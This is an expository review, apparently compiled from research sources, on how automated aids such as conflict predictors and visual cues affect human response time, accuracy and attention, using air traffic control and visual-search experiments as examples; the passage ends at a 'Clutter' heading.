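# How automated aids change human processing time, situation awareness and response

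## The stages between a signal and a response, and the aids that take them over

An automated aid is a device or program that does some or all of a job that a person used to do. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) defined automation in roughly this way. Examples include parking sensors, hospital monitors and autopilots. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and procedures, examine whether people with an aid respond sooner, whether they still know what is going on, and whether they cope when the aid makes an error. The answers depend heavily on which part of the work the aid has taken over.

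An air traffic controller, for example, might be responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, with fifteen aircraft on the radar display. One is flying east, level at 33,000 feet. Another is flying north and climbing through 29,000 feet to 35,000. If neither changes its path, in about five minutes they will pass closer together than the rules allow, which controllers call a conflict. The controller has to notice the conflict, choose which aircraft to move, and tell the pilot in time to prevent it.

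### From the radar display to the instruction

The usual account of how people respond to signals treats a person as a system that takes in signals, processes them and produces actions. The best-known version in human factors is the psychologist Christopher Wickens's information-processing model, which combines the stages of processing with a limited supply of attention. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report by a panel that Wickens chaired, applied this approach to air traffic controllers. It placed five stages between event and action: selective attention, perception, situation awareness (the controller's grasp of what is in the airspace, what it means and what will happen next), planning and decision making, and carrying out the action.

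Sensing comes before any of these stages. Calvin University's *Human Abilities*, a course reading, compares the brief store that holds raw input from the eyes and ears to a frame buffer, the memory that holds one screen's image in a computer. Much of the display may reach this store, but far less gets past it, because people search a crowded screen largely one item at a time. A blinking tag would draw the controller's eyes to the right place, but a future conflict has no such cue, so the controller has to infer it from small signs, such as a changing altitude figure in the block of text beside an aircraft. Clutter makes those signs easier to miss, but removing it is not a simple solution, because the controller may need the same information a moment later.

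In the perception stage, a controller uses long-term memory to recognize the marks on the screen as call signs and altitudes. Expectation speeds up perception but also causes errors. A controller who has just told a pilot to level off at 31,000 feet expects to hear that figure read back, and may "hear" it even when the pilot has said something else.

What the controller has perceived then goes into working memory, where conscious thought takes place. One part of it holds words and digits, and another holds something like a picture of the airspace. The controller needs both to recognise a conflict. The radar display shows altitude only as digits, so the controller must read two numbers, remember them, build a three-dimensional picture in which one aircraft climbs through the other's level, and run the picture forward in time. According to Calvin University, working memory holds about four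 chunks and keeps them for around ten seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. A chunk is whatever the person recognises as one unit. Speaking disturbs the verbal part and scanning disturbs the spatial part, and a controller does both all day. Experience makes the chunks bigger, so an experienced controller may simply see a conflict where a novice has to keep track of two aircraft, two altitudes and a rate of climb.

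When a conflict is familiar, the controller has little to decide and recalls a practised solution from long-term memory, such as stopping the northbound aircraft's climb at 31,000 feet. An unfamiliar conflict takes reasoning, and the controller may test a solution mentally before speaking. The controller then gives the instruction by radio, and even experts sometimes give the right instruction to the wrong aircraft.

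The controller must also remember to check a minute later that the aircraft has levelled off. Psychologists call this ability to remember to do something later prospective memory, and heavy traffic weakens it. The National Research Council attributes the 1991 runway collision of two aircraft at Los Angeles partly to a drastic lapse in prospective memory.

### Attention and workload

Attention limits the flow of information in two ways. It selects what gets processed, so information about an aircraft the controller never looks at doesn't reach the later stages. It is also a resource that the later stages share. *Working Memory and Attention*, a conceptual review, describes this resource as a continuous quantity that a person can divide among processes, each of which runs faster or more accurately the more attention it gets.

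Workload is the share of that limited capacity that a task demands. For controllers, it rises with the number and complexity of events, and falls when events are expected or familiar. A pilot's incorrect readback of an instruction takes almost no effort to fix, but the controller has to monitor continuously to catch it. An aircraft that breaks down on an active runway takes more effort to resolve, because the controller has to invent a solution on the spot. When demands increase, controllers change their methods, put off less urgent jobs or pass work to colleagues. Their performance can therefore look steady while their spare capacity disappears.

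*A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations* contrasts two views of attention. In the older view, all tasks draw on a single pool, so a demanding task leaves less for any other task, whatever its kind. Wickens's multiple resource theory divides attention into separate pools by stage (perceiving and remembering versus choosing and executing an action), by code (spatial versus verbal) and by sense (vision versus hearing). A later version also separates focal from ambient vision, roughly looking at a detail versus keeping a sense of the surroundings. If there is a single pool, an aid that reduces the demands of any task frees capacity for all the others. If there are several, an aid that reduces visual work may do little for a controller overloaded with radio calls, and an aid that adds symbols to the screen may load the channel that needed relief.

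### Four functions that an aid can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts automation into four classes of function that roughly parallel the stages of human processing. An aid from each class could plausibly help the controller with two converging aircraft.

| Function | What the controller would otherwise do | An aid that does it |
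|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Scan the display for the aircraft that matter | A display that brightens aircraft in or about to enter the sector and greys out the rest |
| Information analysis | Combine positions, headings and speeds, and project them forward | A program that calculates how soon two aircraft will meet |
| Decision and action selection | Choose which aircraft to move, and how | A program that proposes stopping the climb at 31,000 feet |
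| Action implementation | Speak the instruction over the radio | A data link that sends the instruction to the cockpit at the press of a key |

Information acquisition automation means an aid that senses, filters, highlights or points to information but leaves its interpretation to the person. It is hard to separate from analysis automation. The National Research Council did not separate the two in 1998, when it counted combining data as part of acquisition, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also groups them under "information automation" in its 2003 Human Factors Design Standard. One of the council's examples of filtering is a display that picks out the pair of aircraft most relevant to avoiding a conflict. The software must first assess which aircraft are likely to conflict, so the highlight the controller sees already depends on analysis.

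Within each function automation can run from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can stand at different levels on different functions. For acquisition, the National Research Council listed six features and rated a system by how many of them it had to a high degree:

- Filtering selects what to look at. It can grey out the other items or remove them from the screen altogether.
- Distribution sends information to the people who need it and withholds it from the rest.
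- Transformation combines or converts raw data, as when software turns two positions and velocities into a time to contact.
- Confidence estimates show how certain the information is, for example how precise a radar position is.
- Integrity checks compare one sensor with another.
- Request handling lets the user ask for information. Software that accepts ordinary language ranks above software that needs an exact string of keystrokes.

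Filtering and confidence estimates may not belong on the same scale, because filtering removes information from the controller's view while a confidence estimate adds it. Two systems with the same overall rating could therefore leave the controller knowing quite different things.

The scale for decisions is older and tidier. It has ten levels, and for the two converging aircraft they would run like this:

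1. The software offers no help.
2. It lists all the possible manoeuvres.
3. It lists a few.
4. It proposes one.
5. It proposes one and sends it to the aircraft if the controller approves.
6. It sends the instruction unless the controller vetoes it within a set time.
7. It sends the instruction and then informs the controller.
8. It informs the controller only on request.
9. It informs the controller only if its own rules call for that.
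10. It acts without regard to the controller.

In the council's scheme, action implementation is done either by hand or by machine. This choice exists only up to level 4, because from level 5 the software carries out the action itself. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA would go no higher than level 4, where the system may suggest a preferred option but do no more. A machine might hand an aircraft over to the next controller alone, because the results are predictable. An instruction to turn or descend is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly.

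### Ranking aids by degree of automation

To study whether more automation does more good or more harm, researchers rank systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the aid does. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it automates a function at a higher level, automates a later function instead of an earlier one, or combines higher levels with a greater number of automated functions. Work with no aid has the lowest degree.

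Take the simplest case, in which each aid serves one function. Number the functions from 1 to 4 and call this number *s*. Give the level a number *l*, from 1 for low to 3 for high. Aid B then has a higher degree of automation than aid A if

*s*(B) ≥ *s*(A) and *l*(B) ≥ *l*(A), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

A display that removes irrelevant aircraft, at (1, 3), ranks above one that only dims them, at (1, 1). A program that proposes a single manoeuvre, at (3, 2), ranks above both the dimming display and a program that lists every manoeuvre, at (3, 1).

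The rules do not rank the display that removes irrelevant aircraft, at (1, 3), against the program that lists every manoeuvre, at (3, 1), because the display has the higher level and the program has the later function. Adding up the numbers does not settle the order, because the result depends on how each number is weighted. The plain sum is 4 for both, but counting the level double puts the display ahead by 7 to 5, and counting the function double puts the program ahead by the same margin. Choosing the right weights would require knowing how many steps of level one step of function is worth, which nobody has measured. A claim that one aid is "more automated" than another is therefore sound for some pairs and meaningless for others. The later discussion of situation awareness covers how a rising degree of automation affects people.

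The ranking rules need the levels to be at least ordered, but the National Research Council described its levels as qualitative and relative, and expressly did not intend them as an ordinal scale. This is mostly not a problem, since few people would deny that software which acts unless someone stops it does more than software which lists options. The order is less certain at the higher levels, where a controller who never thinks to ask could learn more from a system at level 9 than from one at level 8.

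### How far to trust the stages

A more basic objection is that people do not work in stages at all, or not in this order. A controller who is unsure how fast the northbound aircraft is climbing will call the pilot and ask, using an action to aid perception. The controller's picture of the traffic also guides where they look next, so a late stage feeds back into the earliest one. The National Research Council accepted that people skip steps in its own model and return to earlier ones. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) likewise says that only the simplest kind of choice reaction runs straight from perception through decision to movement.

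*Dual-Task Performance*, a theoretical paper on how people do two things at once, argues that stage theory does not determine the number, kind or order of stages. For example, if retrieving something from memory is part of choosing a response, as some researchers have suggested, it is unclear whether the two count as one stage or two.

The National Research Council acknowledged that acquiring information and selecting an action interact through feedback loops, in people and in machines, but found it convenient to treat their automation separately. Parasuraman and colleagues present their four functions as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. These practical reasons reasonably justify using the model to sort aids, since a designer can tell a highlight from a recommendation without a theory of the mind. They give less support to predictions based on the model, because an aid for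 one function can change how the person performs another. For example, a recommendation to stop the northbound aircraft's climb also shows the controller where to look. Researchers can find the size of such effects only by measuring them.

### Reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design first by how it affects human performance. Reliability, the share of cases in which the aid gives the correct output, is one of their secondary criteria. A conflict predictor that is right in 95 of every 100 encounters has a reliability of 0.95. This measure does not distinguish missed conflicts from false alerts, which people react to differently.

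Errors in earlier functions also affect an aid for a later one, and the controller sees only the final output. The FAA gives the example of a conflict predictor that uses two kinds of radar. A wrong prediction may come from bad data in either, or from the algorithm that combines them. Suppose the radar data are right in 99 per cent of cases, and the algorithm is right in 97 per cent of the cases where it has good data. If bad data always make the prediction wrong, it is right in 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96 per cent, of cases.

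Engineers estimate such figures in advance with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. In the National Research Council's example, the radar function fails if the antennas, the computers, the displays or the controller's attention to the displays fails. The computers fail only if the main one and its backup both fail. The council urged extreme caution about a result such as 0.997, because it is an average with a wide margin of error and depends on estimates for software and people that are very hard to make. The result also omits any cause the analysts failed to imagine. The council doubted that any analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach control centre with a backhoe, as one did.

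## What response time is made of, and how an aid changes it

Response time runs from the onset of a signal to the start of the person's action. For the controller with two converging aircraft, it starts when the conflict first appears in the radar data and ends when the controller keys the microphone. Processing time is the part of that interval spent perceiving, interpreting and deciding. The rest includes the time nerve signals take to travel and any wait while the controller is busy with something else. Movement time is the duration of the action that follows, here the few seconds it takes to speak the instruction.

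Laboratory experiments often ignore movement time because pressing a key under one's finger takes almost no time. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* that in realistic computer tasks, the movement often takes longer than everything before it. Measured movement time can also include part of the decision. When an experiment has people lift a finger from a home button and then press a target, some lift it before they have finished deciding.

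### Donders's subtraction method

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders published a way to time a mental step that nobody can observe. He measured how long people took to respond to a signal when they knew in advance what to do and when they had to choose between responses, and he treated the difference as the time needed to choose. *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, a historical report, gives some of his results. When people signalled with the right hand for a red light and the left for a white one, the choice added 0.154 seconds. When they repeated a vowel they had just heard, choosing between two vowels added 0.056 seconds, and choosing among five added 0.086.

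Comparing people with and without an aid is the same kind of subtraction. If controllers find conflicts in 30 seconds without highlighting and in 10 seconds with it, highlighting saves 20 seconds, but the comparison doesn't show which stages got shorter. Highlighting may have shortened the search, changed how carefully controllers judged each pair of aircraft, or both.

Donders had doubts of this kind himself. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his comparison with a person who can enter a room from either of two sides and is unlikely to take the same time from each to leave by a third door. The paper goes further and argues that researchers can't treat brain activity as a sum of separate parts, because waves of activity travel across the cortex. But its evidence comes from brain recordings, and response times could still behave roughly as if stages add up.

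One can test whether two stages of a response are separate by making both harder at once. If they are separate, the delays should add. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word. They were slower when the colour was paler and when the word named a different colour, and the two delays added. In *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005), people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 45. They took longer when the number was spelled out, when it was closer to 45 and when they had to tap twice instead of once, and none of these changes altered the effect of the others. Stages therefore seem separable in quick laboratory judgements. An aid changes a task much more than a second tap does, and researchers would have to run the same test on it before attributing the time it saves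 to one stage.

### Choosing a response and making the movement

People take longer to respond when more signals are possible, but the increase is small. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick, acting as his own participant, pressed one of up to ten keys to match whichever lamp lit up. A year later Ray Hyman, an American psychologist, showed that the time also depends on how likely each signal is. The result is the Hick–Hyman law:

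*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*

Here *a* is the time that does not depend on the choice, *H* is the uncertainty in bits, and *b* is the time each bit adds. With *n* equally likely options, *H* = log₂ *n*, so *H* is 3 bits for eight options and 2 bits for four. When the options have unequal probabilities *p*, *H* is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, which is lower than log₂ *n*.

Aids for decision and action selection act on *H*. A program that cuts eight possible manoeuvres to four removes one bit. In Hick's task each bit added about 0.2 seconds to response time, so the program saves about that much. Suppose the program instead leaves four manoeuvres on the list and marks one that is right nine times in ten, with the other three equally likely. Uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 0.63, which saves about 0.27 seconds, but reading the mark could easily take longer.

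Often the saving would be smaller still. Liu and colleagues report that each bit adds almost no time when the response matches the signal naturally, as when people press whichever key vibrates under their fingers. In one experiment, two months of practice cut the added time from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. The law also covers only simple reactions, from roughly 1 to 4 bits. It does not describe a controller who must think through the consequences of each manoeuvre.

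Liu and colleagues show that the law gives no reason to break long lists into categories, although designers cite it as one. Under the law, choosing from 32 items on one page would take *a* + 5*b*. Choosing one of four categories and then one of eight items would take 2*a* + 5*b*, because the person has to react twice. Categories do help someone who must search the list, since search time grows faster than the logarithm of the list's length.

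For the movement, the psychologist Paul Fitts found a similar relation in 1954. In Fitts's law the time to reach a target at distance *D* with width *W* is

*T* = *a* + *b* × log₂(2*D*/*W*)

with different values of *a* and *b*. Action implementation aids work on this part. If the controller sends instructions by data link, moving the pointer 20 centimetres to a button 1 centimetre wide has a difficulty of 5.3 bits. Placing the button 5 centimetres away instead removes 2 bits, or 0.3 seconds if each bit costs 0.15. Replacing several seconds of speech with a single click would save much more, but all of that saving comes after the response has begun.

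### Speed against accuracy

Neither law deals with errors, and people can nearly always respond faster if they accept more of them. Evidence accumulation models explain this trade. In the version that Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, use, each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The first total to reach its threshold decides the answer, and the response time is

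*T* = *t*₀ + (threshold − starting point) / rate

where *t*₀ is the time to take in the signal and produce the movement. Suppose evidence for "conflict" starts at zero, grows by 50 units a second and has to reach 100. The decision takes 2 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 80 saves 0.4 seconds, but the wrong answer now has a better chance of getting there first.

An aid can change each term. A clearer display should raise the rate. Advice can speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the total for the other answer (inhibition). Excitation makes responses faster. Inhibition prevents errors without making correct answers faster, and it slows people down when the advice is wrong.

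Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, tested whether advice adds evidence for the answer it recommends, inhibits the other answer, or both. Their 24 participants each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, half of them with advice that was right 90 per cent of the time. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89 to 94 per cent but saved no time: correct answers took 2.08 seconds with it and 2.03 without. Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 73 per cent and slowed correct answers from 2.02 to 2.48 seconds. These results mostly reflect inhibition, which the payment scheme encouraged because following wrong advice cost participants far more than rejecting correct advice. *Automated decision aids* reports that people do accumulate evidence directly from advice when the aid is highly reliable.

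Thresholds can also change. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, had people accept or reject advice about fractures in X-rays. Participants responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice was labeled "AI" than when it supposedly came from other participants. In the study's model, a higher threshold accounted for the delay.

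An aid can also improve speed and accuracy together. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, trials in which people had to work out which ship was hostile took an average of 15.85 steps with an aid and 20.01 without, and accuracy was higher with the aid. This probably differs from the aircraft experiment because people in the ship task had to gather evidence. Strickland and colleagues showed only one pair of aircraft at a time, so there was nothing to search for, but they expect an aid that reliably directs attention to save time.

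Most accumulation models come from tasks in which the evidence stays constant or changes only occasionally. But evidence about whether two converging aircraft will collide gets stronger as they get closer. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* extends the approach to such collision threats, where waiting gives a person better evidence but less time to use it.

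### When two signals come close together

A person who is still choosing a response to one signal responds late to the next, a delay called the psychological refractory period. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even a simple button press can delay a second response by half a second or more. At 30 miles an hour, a half-second delay adds about 7 metres to a car's stopping distance.

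*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* places the hold-up in the selection of a response, which happens for one task at a time, while perception and movement can mostly overlap with another task. Sigman and Dehaene's model identifies this stage with the accumulation of evidence. If the second signal comes *s* seconds after the first, the wait is

wait = (*P*₁ + *C*₁) − (*s* + *P*₂), or zero if this is negative

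where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the times to perceive the two signals and *C*₁ is the time to decide about the first. Take 0.1 seconds for each perception, 0.4 for the decision and a gap of 0.1. The second decision then has to wait 0.3 seconds.

A flashing border that halves the time to perceive the second signal does not speed up the response in this case, because the person perceives the signal 0.05 seconds sooner and then waits 0.05 seconds longer. Automating the response to the first signal would remove the wait. An alarm may create a wait, since it is itself a second signal, so a designer might do better to delay a less urgent alert briefly.

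Researchers disagree about why people handle the decisions one at a time. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes two explanations, that the limit is built into the mind or that people choose to work serially as a strategy. Training can help more if the second is right. The question hardly matters for a controller with five minutes to spare, but it matters more for a driver, who may have only two seconds.

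### Searching 28 pairs

An aid can save far more time on a long search than on a single quick choice. Suppose the sector holds eight aircraft, any two of which might be in conflict, which makes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Suppose also that each pair takes 2 seconds to check, about what participants in the aircraft experiment needed. If one pair is in conflict and is equally likely to come anywhere in the search, the controller finds it on average at position 14.5, after 29 seconds. Most of that time is spent checking pairs that are not in conflict. Real controllers are faster because they can dismiss many pairs at a glance.

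In this example, information acquisition automation now highlights three pairs, and the conflict is among them in 80 per cent of cases. In those cases, the controller finds it after 4 seconds on average. In the other 20 per cent, a controller who checks the highlighted pairs first spends 6 seconds on them and then an average of 26 seconds on the remaining 25 pairs, 32 seconds in all. A controller who stops after the highlighted pairs misses the conflict.

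For the controller who carries on, the mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 32 = 9.6 seconds, down from 29. The aid cuts the average by two thirds, but the controller responds 3 seconds more slowly when it is wrong.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, so removing aircraft from the search also saves a lot of time. If the display could safely grey out four of the eight aircraft, only 6 pairs would remain and the mean search time would fall by 22 seconds, to 7. Halving the number of manoeuvres to choose from saves about 0.2 seconds under the Hick–Hyman law, around a hundredth as much.

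### When an aid saves time at all

The example leaves out the time it takes to deal with the aid itself. The controller has to notice the highlights, read them and perhaps work out why the software picked those pairs. Call this extra time *c*. It does not include checking the three pairs, which the 4 and 32 seconds already cover. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, here the share of conflicts that fall among the highlighted pairs. The aid saves time on average if

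*c* < *r* × (time saved when it is right) − (1 − *r*) × (time lost when it is wrong)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 3 = 19.4 seconds, so the aid is worth having if it takes 5 seconds to read but not if it takes 20.

For a search through *N* pairs at *t* seconds each, with *k* of them highlighted, the condition simplifies to

*c* < *t* × (*rN* − *k*) / 2

If the aid took no time to read, it would help whenever *r* was greater than *k*/*N*, or 3/28, which is how often three pairs picked at random would include the conflict. With *c* at 5 seconds, reliability has to exceed 8/28, or about 29 per cent. Both thresholds are low because finding a conflict among 28 pairs takes far longer than checking a pair that someone has pointed out.

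An aid cannot save a careful person any time when checking its advice takes as long as doing the job. The participants who judged single pairs of aircraft could check the advice only by making the same judgement themselves. Their correct answers came about 0.09 seconds later with the aid than without it, when times are weighted by the aid's 90 per cent reliability, but their overall accuracy rose from 89 to about 92 per cent.

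The aid's own delay is also part of *c*. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, the system showed its recommendation at the end of a spoken case description. In 103 of the 306 cases with a correct recommendation, clinicians answered and moved on before it appeared.

Usually there is no conflict, and an unaided controller needs 56 seconds to confirm this by checking all 28 pairs. A controller who has the aid but still checks every pair needs 56 seconds plus *c*. The aid saves time here only if the controller relies on it and leaves the other 25 pairs unchecked, but a controller who does this misses one in five of the conflicts that occur.

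### Why averages mislead

Aided searches take 9.6 seconds on average, but almost none take close to that time. Eighty per cent end within 6 seconds, and the rest are spread between 8 and 56. The median is 4 seconds. Safety depends on how often the response comes too late, which in turn depends on the time budget, or how long the controller has to act. The table leaves out *c* and gives the share of conflicts that the controller fails to find in time.

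| Time budget | No aid | Aid, with a full search if the highlights fail | Aid, stopping after the highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 64% | 14% | 20% |
| 40 seconds | 29% | 6% | 20% |
| 60 seconds | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When time is short, even the controller who stops early does better with the aid than without it. With a full minute, that controller misses a fifth of the conflicts, all of which an unaided search would have caught. Reading time can also push a careful search over the limit. If *c* is 5 seconds, the longest careful search takes 61 seconds.

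Response times are skewed even when there is nothing to search. In the accumulation example, evidence growing at 50 units a second reached the threshold in 2 seconds. At 75 units a second it takes 1.3 seconds, and at 25 it takes 4. Slowing the rate by 25 units a second therefore adds more time than raising it by the same amount saves, which gives the distribution a long tail of slow responses. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* notes that response times do not follow any of the common statistical distributions, so a mean and a standard deviation describe the slowest cases poorly. Drivers' takeover times also have a long tail.

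Aids also differ in how they change the spread of response times. In Sigman and Dehaene's experiment, requiring a second tap slowed responses by 249 milliseconds but raised their standard deviation by only about 1 millisecond. Making the decision harder, by using numbers closer to 45, slowed responses by just 41 milliseconds but raised the standard deviation by 19. An aid that simplifies the movement should therefore speed up all responses by about the same amount, while one that makes the decision easier should also shorten the tail of slow responses.

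Missed signals distort the average further, because a conflict that nobody finds has no response time. If an experimenter averages response times only for the conflicts that people found, the controller who stops after three pairs has an average of 4 seconds, and the one who goes on to find the rest has an average of 9.6 seconds.

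## Aids that show people where to look

A cue is a mark, arrow or highlight that directs a person's attention to a place or object, such as a red circle around two converging aircraft. Cues are the simplest form of information acquisition automation. Radiologists use software that circles possible tumours. Soldiers and pilots can see cues laid over their view of the real world through a head-mounted display, such as a visor or glasses with a transparent screen.

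A cue saves time by replacing a search with a single check. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which people looked for an object in a room. This took about 10 seconds without help and about 5 with a cue that was always right. The team estimates that inspecting a wrong object took 0.29 seconds, while confirming the right one and responding took 4.6. Confirmation and response therefore took up almost all of the 5 seconds with the cue. People could get much faster only by skipping the confirmation, but then they would not notice if the cue was wrong.

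### Directing the eyes or improving the look

A cue could prevent misses by sending the eyes to places they would otherwise have skipped, or by helping a person process an item better once they look at it. Radiology researchers distinguish between search errors, in which the person never looks at the target, and recognition errors, in which the person looks at it briefly without recognising it. This distinction makes the two explanations testable. If a cue directs the eyes, it should remove search errors, so that most of the remaining misses are recognition errors. If it improves processing, it should reduce recognition errors, and the eyes should come no closer to missed targets than before.

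Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, tested both predictions with an eye tracker. Students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 24 letters on a cloudy grey background. Half the displays contained a T. Every display appeared twice. In the first experiment, which had 20 participants, one of the two copies had a yellow box around every letter. The boxes showed where the letters were, but not which one was the T.

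The boxes clearly reduced misses only for the faintest Ts, about 15 steps from the background on a 256-step grey scale. Without boxes, people who missed a faint T had usually not looked close to it. With boxes, their eyes came about as close to the faint Ts they missed as to the ones they found. They also looked closer to faint Ls, some of which they had apparently skipped without boxes. The boxes mostly changed where people looked. They may also have improved processing a little, since each look was shorter, perhaps because people no longer had to work out exactly where the letter was.

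Li and colleagues showed each display twice, which also let them test whether people miss the same targets each time. If a person misses 30 per cent of the Ts on each showing and the misses are random, 9 per cent of the Ts (0.3 × 0.3) should go unnoticed both times. If the person always overlooks the same Ts, that figure should be 30 per cent. They found both random and repeatable misses, and most of the misses that the boxes prevented in the second experiment were repeatable. A second unaided search of such a display is therefore a poor substitute for a cue, because people will tend to miss some of the same faint letters again.

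The boxes could also slow people down. In the second experiment, only a quarter of the displays had boxes, and on those displays the 18 participants took longer to find the clearer Ts without missing fewer of them. A box draws the eyes to a faint L as well as to a faint T, and each extra L takes time to reject. The boxes did not significantly slow people in the first experiment, where they appeared on half the displays, so part of the delay may come from novelty.

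### Targets outside the field of view

A box works when the whole scene fits on a screen. In a large scene the target may be off to one side, where a mark on it is no use until the person turns. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, compared several cues under these conditions. The 33 participants wore a headset whose display covered 43 degrees of a virtual landscape about 157 degrees wide, and they looked for one object among 18. These are the results for single cues that were always right:

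| Cue | Mean search time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 s | 26% |
| Picture of the target | 8.9 s | 17% |
| Small map with the target highlighted | 7.4 s | 13% |
| Arrow hovering above the target | 5.7 s | 7% |
| Highlight around the target | 5.0 s | 5% |
| Arrow in the middle of the display, pointing towards the target | 4.4 s | 4% |
| Line from the middle of the display to the target | 2.9 s | 2% |

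The line probably worked best because one end is always in view, showing the person which way to turn, and the other end lies on the target. Combining two cues can have the same effect. People took 4.0 seconds on average when a general cue (the map or the central arrow) was paired with a precise one, compared with 4.8 for precise cues alone and 5.9 for general cues alone. On a wide desktop monitor and in virtual reality, where people could notice a precise cue out of the corner of an eye, adding a general cue brought no significant gain.

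In another block of trials, the cue marked the wrong object one time in six. When the cue was wrong, participants failed to choose the right object 51 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it was right and 25 per cent when there was no cue. They took 7.0 seconds with a wrong cue and 4.4 with a right one, so some of them evidently checked the cue, but often not well enough. This is automation bias, in which people follow an aid instead of searching for themselves.

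The most helpful cue may also be the most dangerous one when it is wrong. In the 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues, 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. Warden's later work gives this idea only weak support. Across its three experiments, pairs of cues beat single cues when they were right and led to more errors when they were wrong, but the increase in errors was only 0.15 standard deviations, too small for a designer to give up the faster cue.

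### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling is focusing on one source for so long that one misses important events elsewhere. A cue can cause it by drawing a person's attention to one object while something more important nearby is unmarked.

The classic evidence comes from military simulations. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain while doing a second task. Half steered through the terrain, and half watched a path that someone else had steered. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were either 100 or 75 per cent reliable. Cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When an unexpected target appeared with a cued object, people detected it more often if the cues were only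 75 per cent reliable.

Warden looked for the same effect and did not clearly find it. In one of every six trials, the scene also contained an improvised explosive device, which the aid never cued. Participants were instructed to give the explosive priority over the ordinary target. In the headset experiment, they missed about 65 per cent of the explosives but only about 11 per cent of the ordinary targets on the same trials. They missed somewhat more explosives when the aid cued the ordinary target, but the difference was not significant, even when the data from all three experiments were combined (p = 0.14).

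This null result is weak evidence against tunnelling, because each headset participant had only two trials in which an explosive appeared without any cue, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. But people missed most of the explosives whether or not there was a cue, which suggests that not expecting a target mattered much more than having a cue on something else.

### Ending the search too early

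People can also miss an unmarked target because they stop looking. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) measured this in 163 people, most of whom took part online. Each person searched 300 displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls, and a third of the displays contained a T.

One group had no cues. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle marked it 75 per cent of the time for one group and 25 per cent for the other. The experimenters did not tell either group how accurate the circles were.

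| | No circles | Circles right 25% of the time | Circles right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle marked the T | – | 84%, in 2.4 s | 89%, in 1.5 s |
| Ts found when the circle marked an L | 63%, in 3.3 s (no circle) | 62%, in 3.6 s | 42%, in 3.4 s |
| All Ts found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to answer "no T" when the circle marked an L | 4.4 s (no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
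| Time to answer "no T" with no circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The more accurate circles helped overall, but when one marked an L, people missed 58 per cent of the Ts elsewhere, compared with 37 per cent for people without circles. They missed more because they stopped searching sooner. When a display had no T, people with the accurate circles gave up more than a second earlier than people without circles. When they did find a T outside the circle, they took about as long as people without circles (the small differences were not significant).

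Stopping early was partly reasonable. Out of 300 displays, 100 contained a T. The accurate circles marked an L in 25 of those and in another 100 displays with no T. When the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 25 in 125, or 20 per cent. With the inaccurate circles, it was 75 in 175, or 43 per cent. People had some sense of this difference but underestimated how good the accurate circles were and overestimated the inaccurate ones.

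Strategy may not fully explain why people stopped searching early. In Moher's earlier work, people also stopped early when a conspicuous object appeared, even though it was never the target and they had no reason to use it as a guide. But the inaccurate circles in the 2024 experiment were just as conspicuous as the accurate ones and did not make people stop early.

In the two groups with circles, a display without a circle never contained a T, so anyone who noticed this could have answered at once. Few people seem to have noticed, since the group with accurate circles still spent 3.5 seconds on such displays and guessed 18 per cent of the time that they had a T. Even so, a vague sense of the pattern could explain some of the general speeding up in that group.

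Early quitting and attentional tunnelling are hard to distinguish using detection rates alone. The military personnel in Yeh and Wickens's experiment may have missed unexpected targets because they kept their attention on the cued object, or because they stopped searching once they had found it. The remedies differ, because people who dwell on the cue need a reason to look away from it and people who quit early need a reason to keep searching.

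### Clutter

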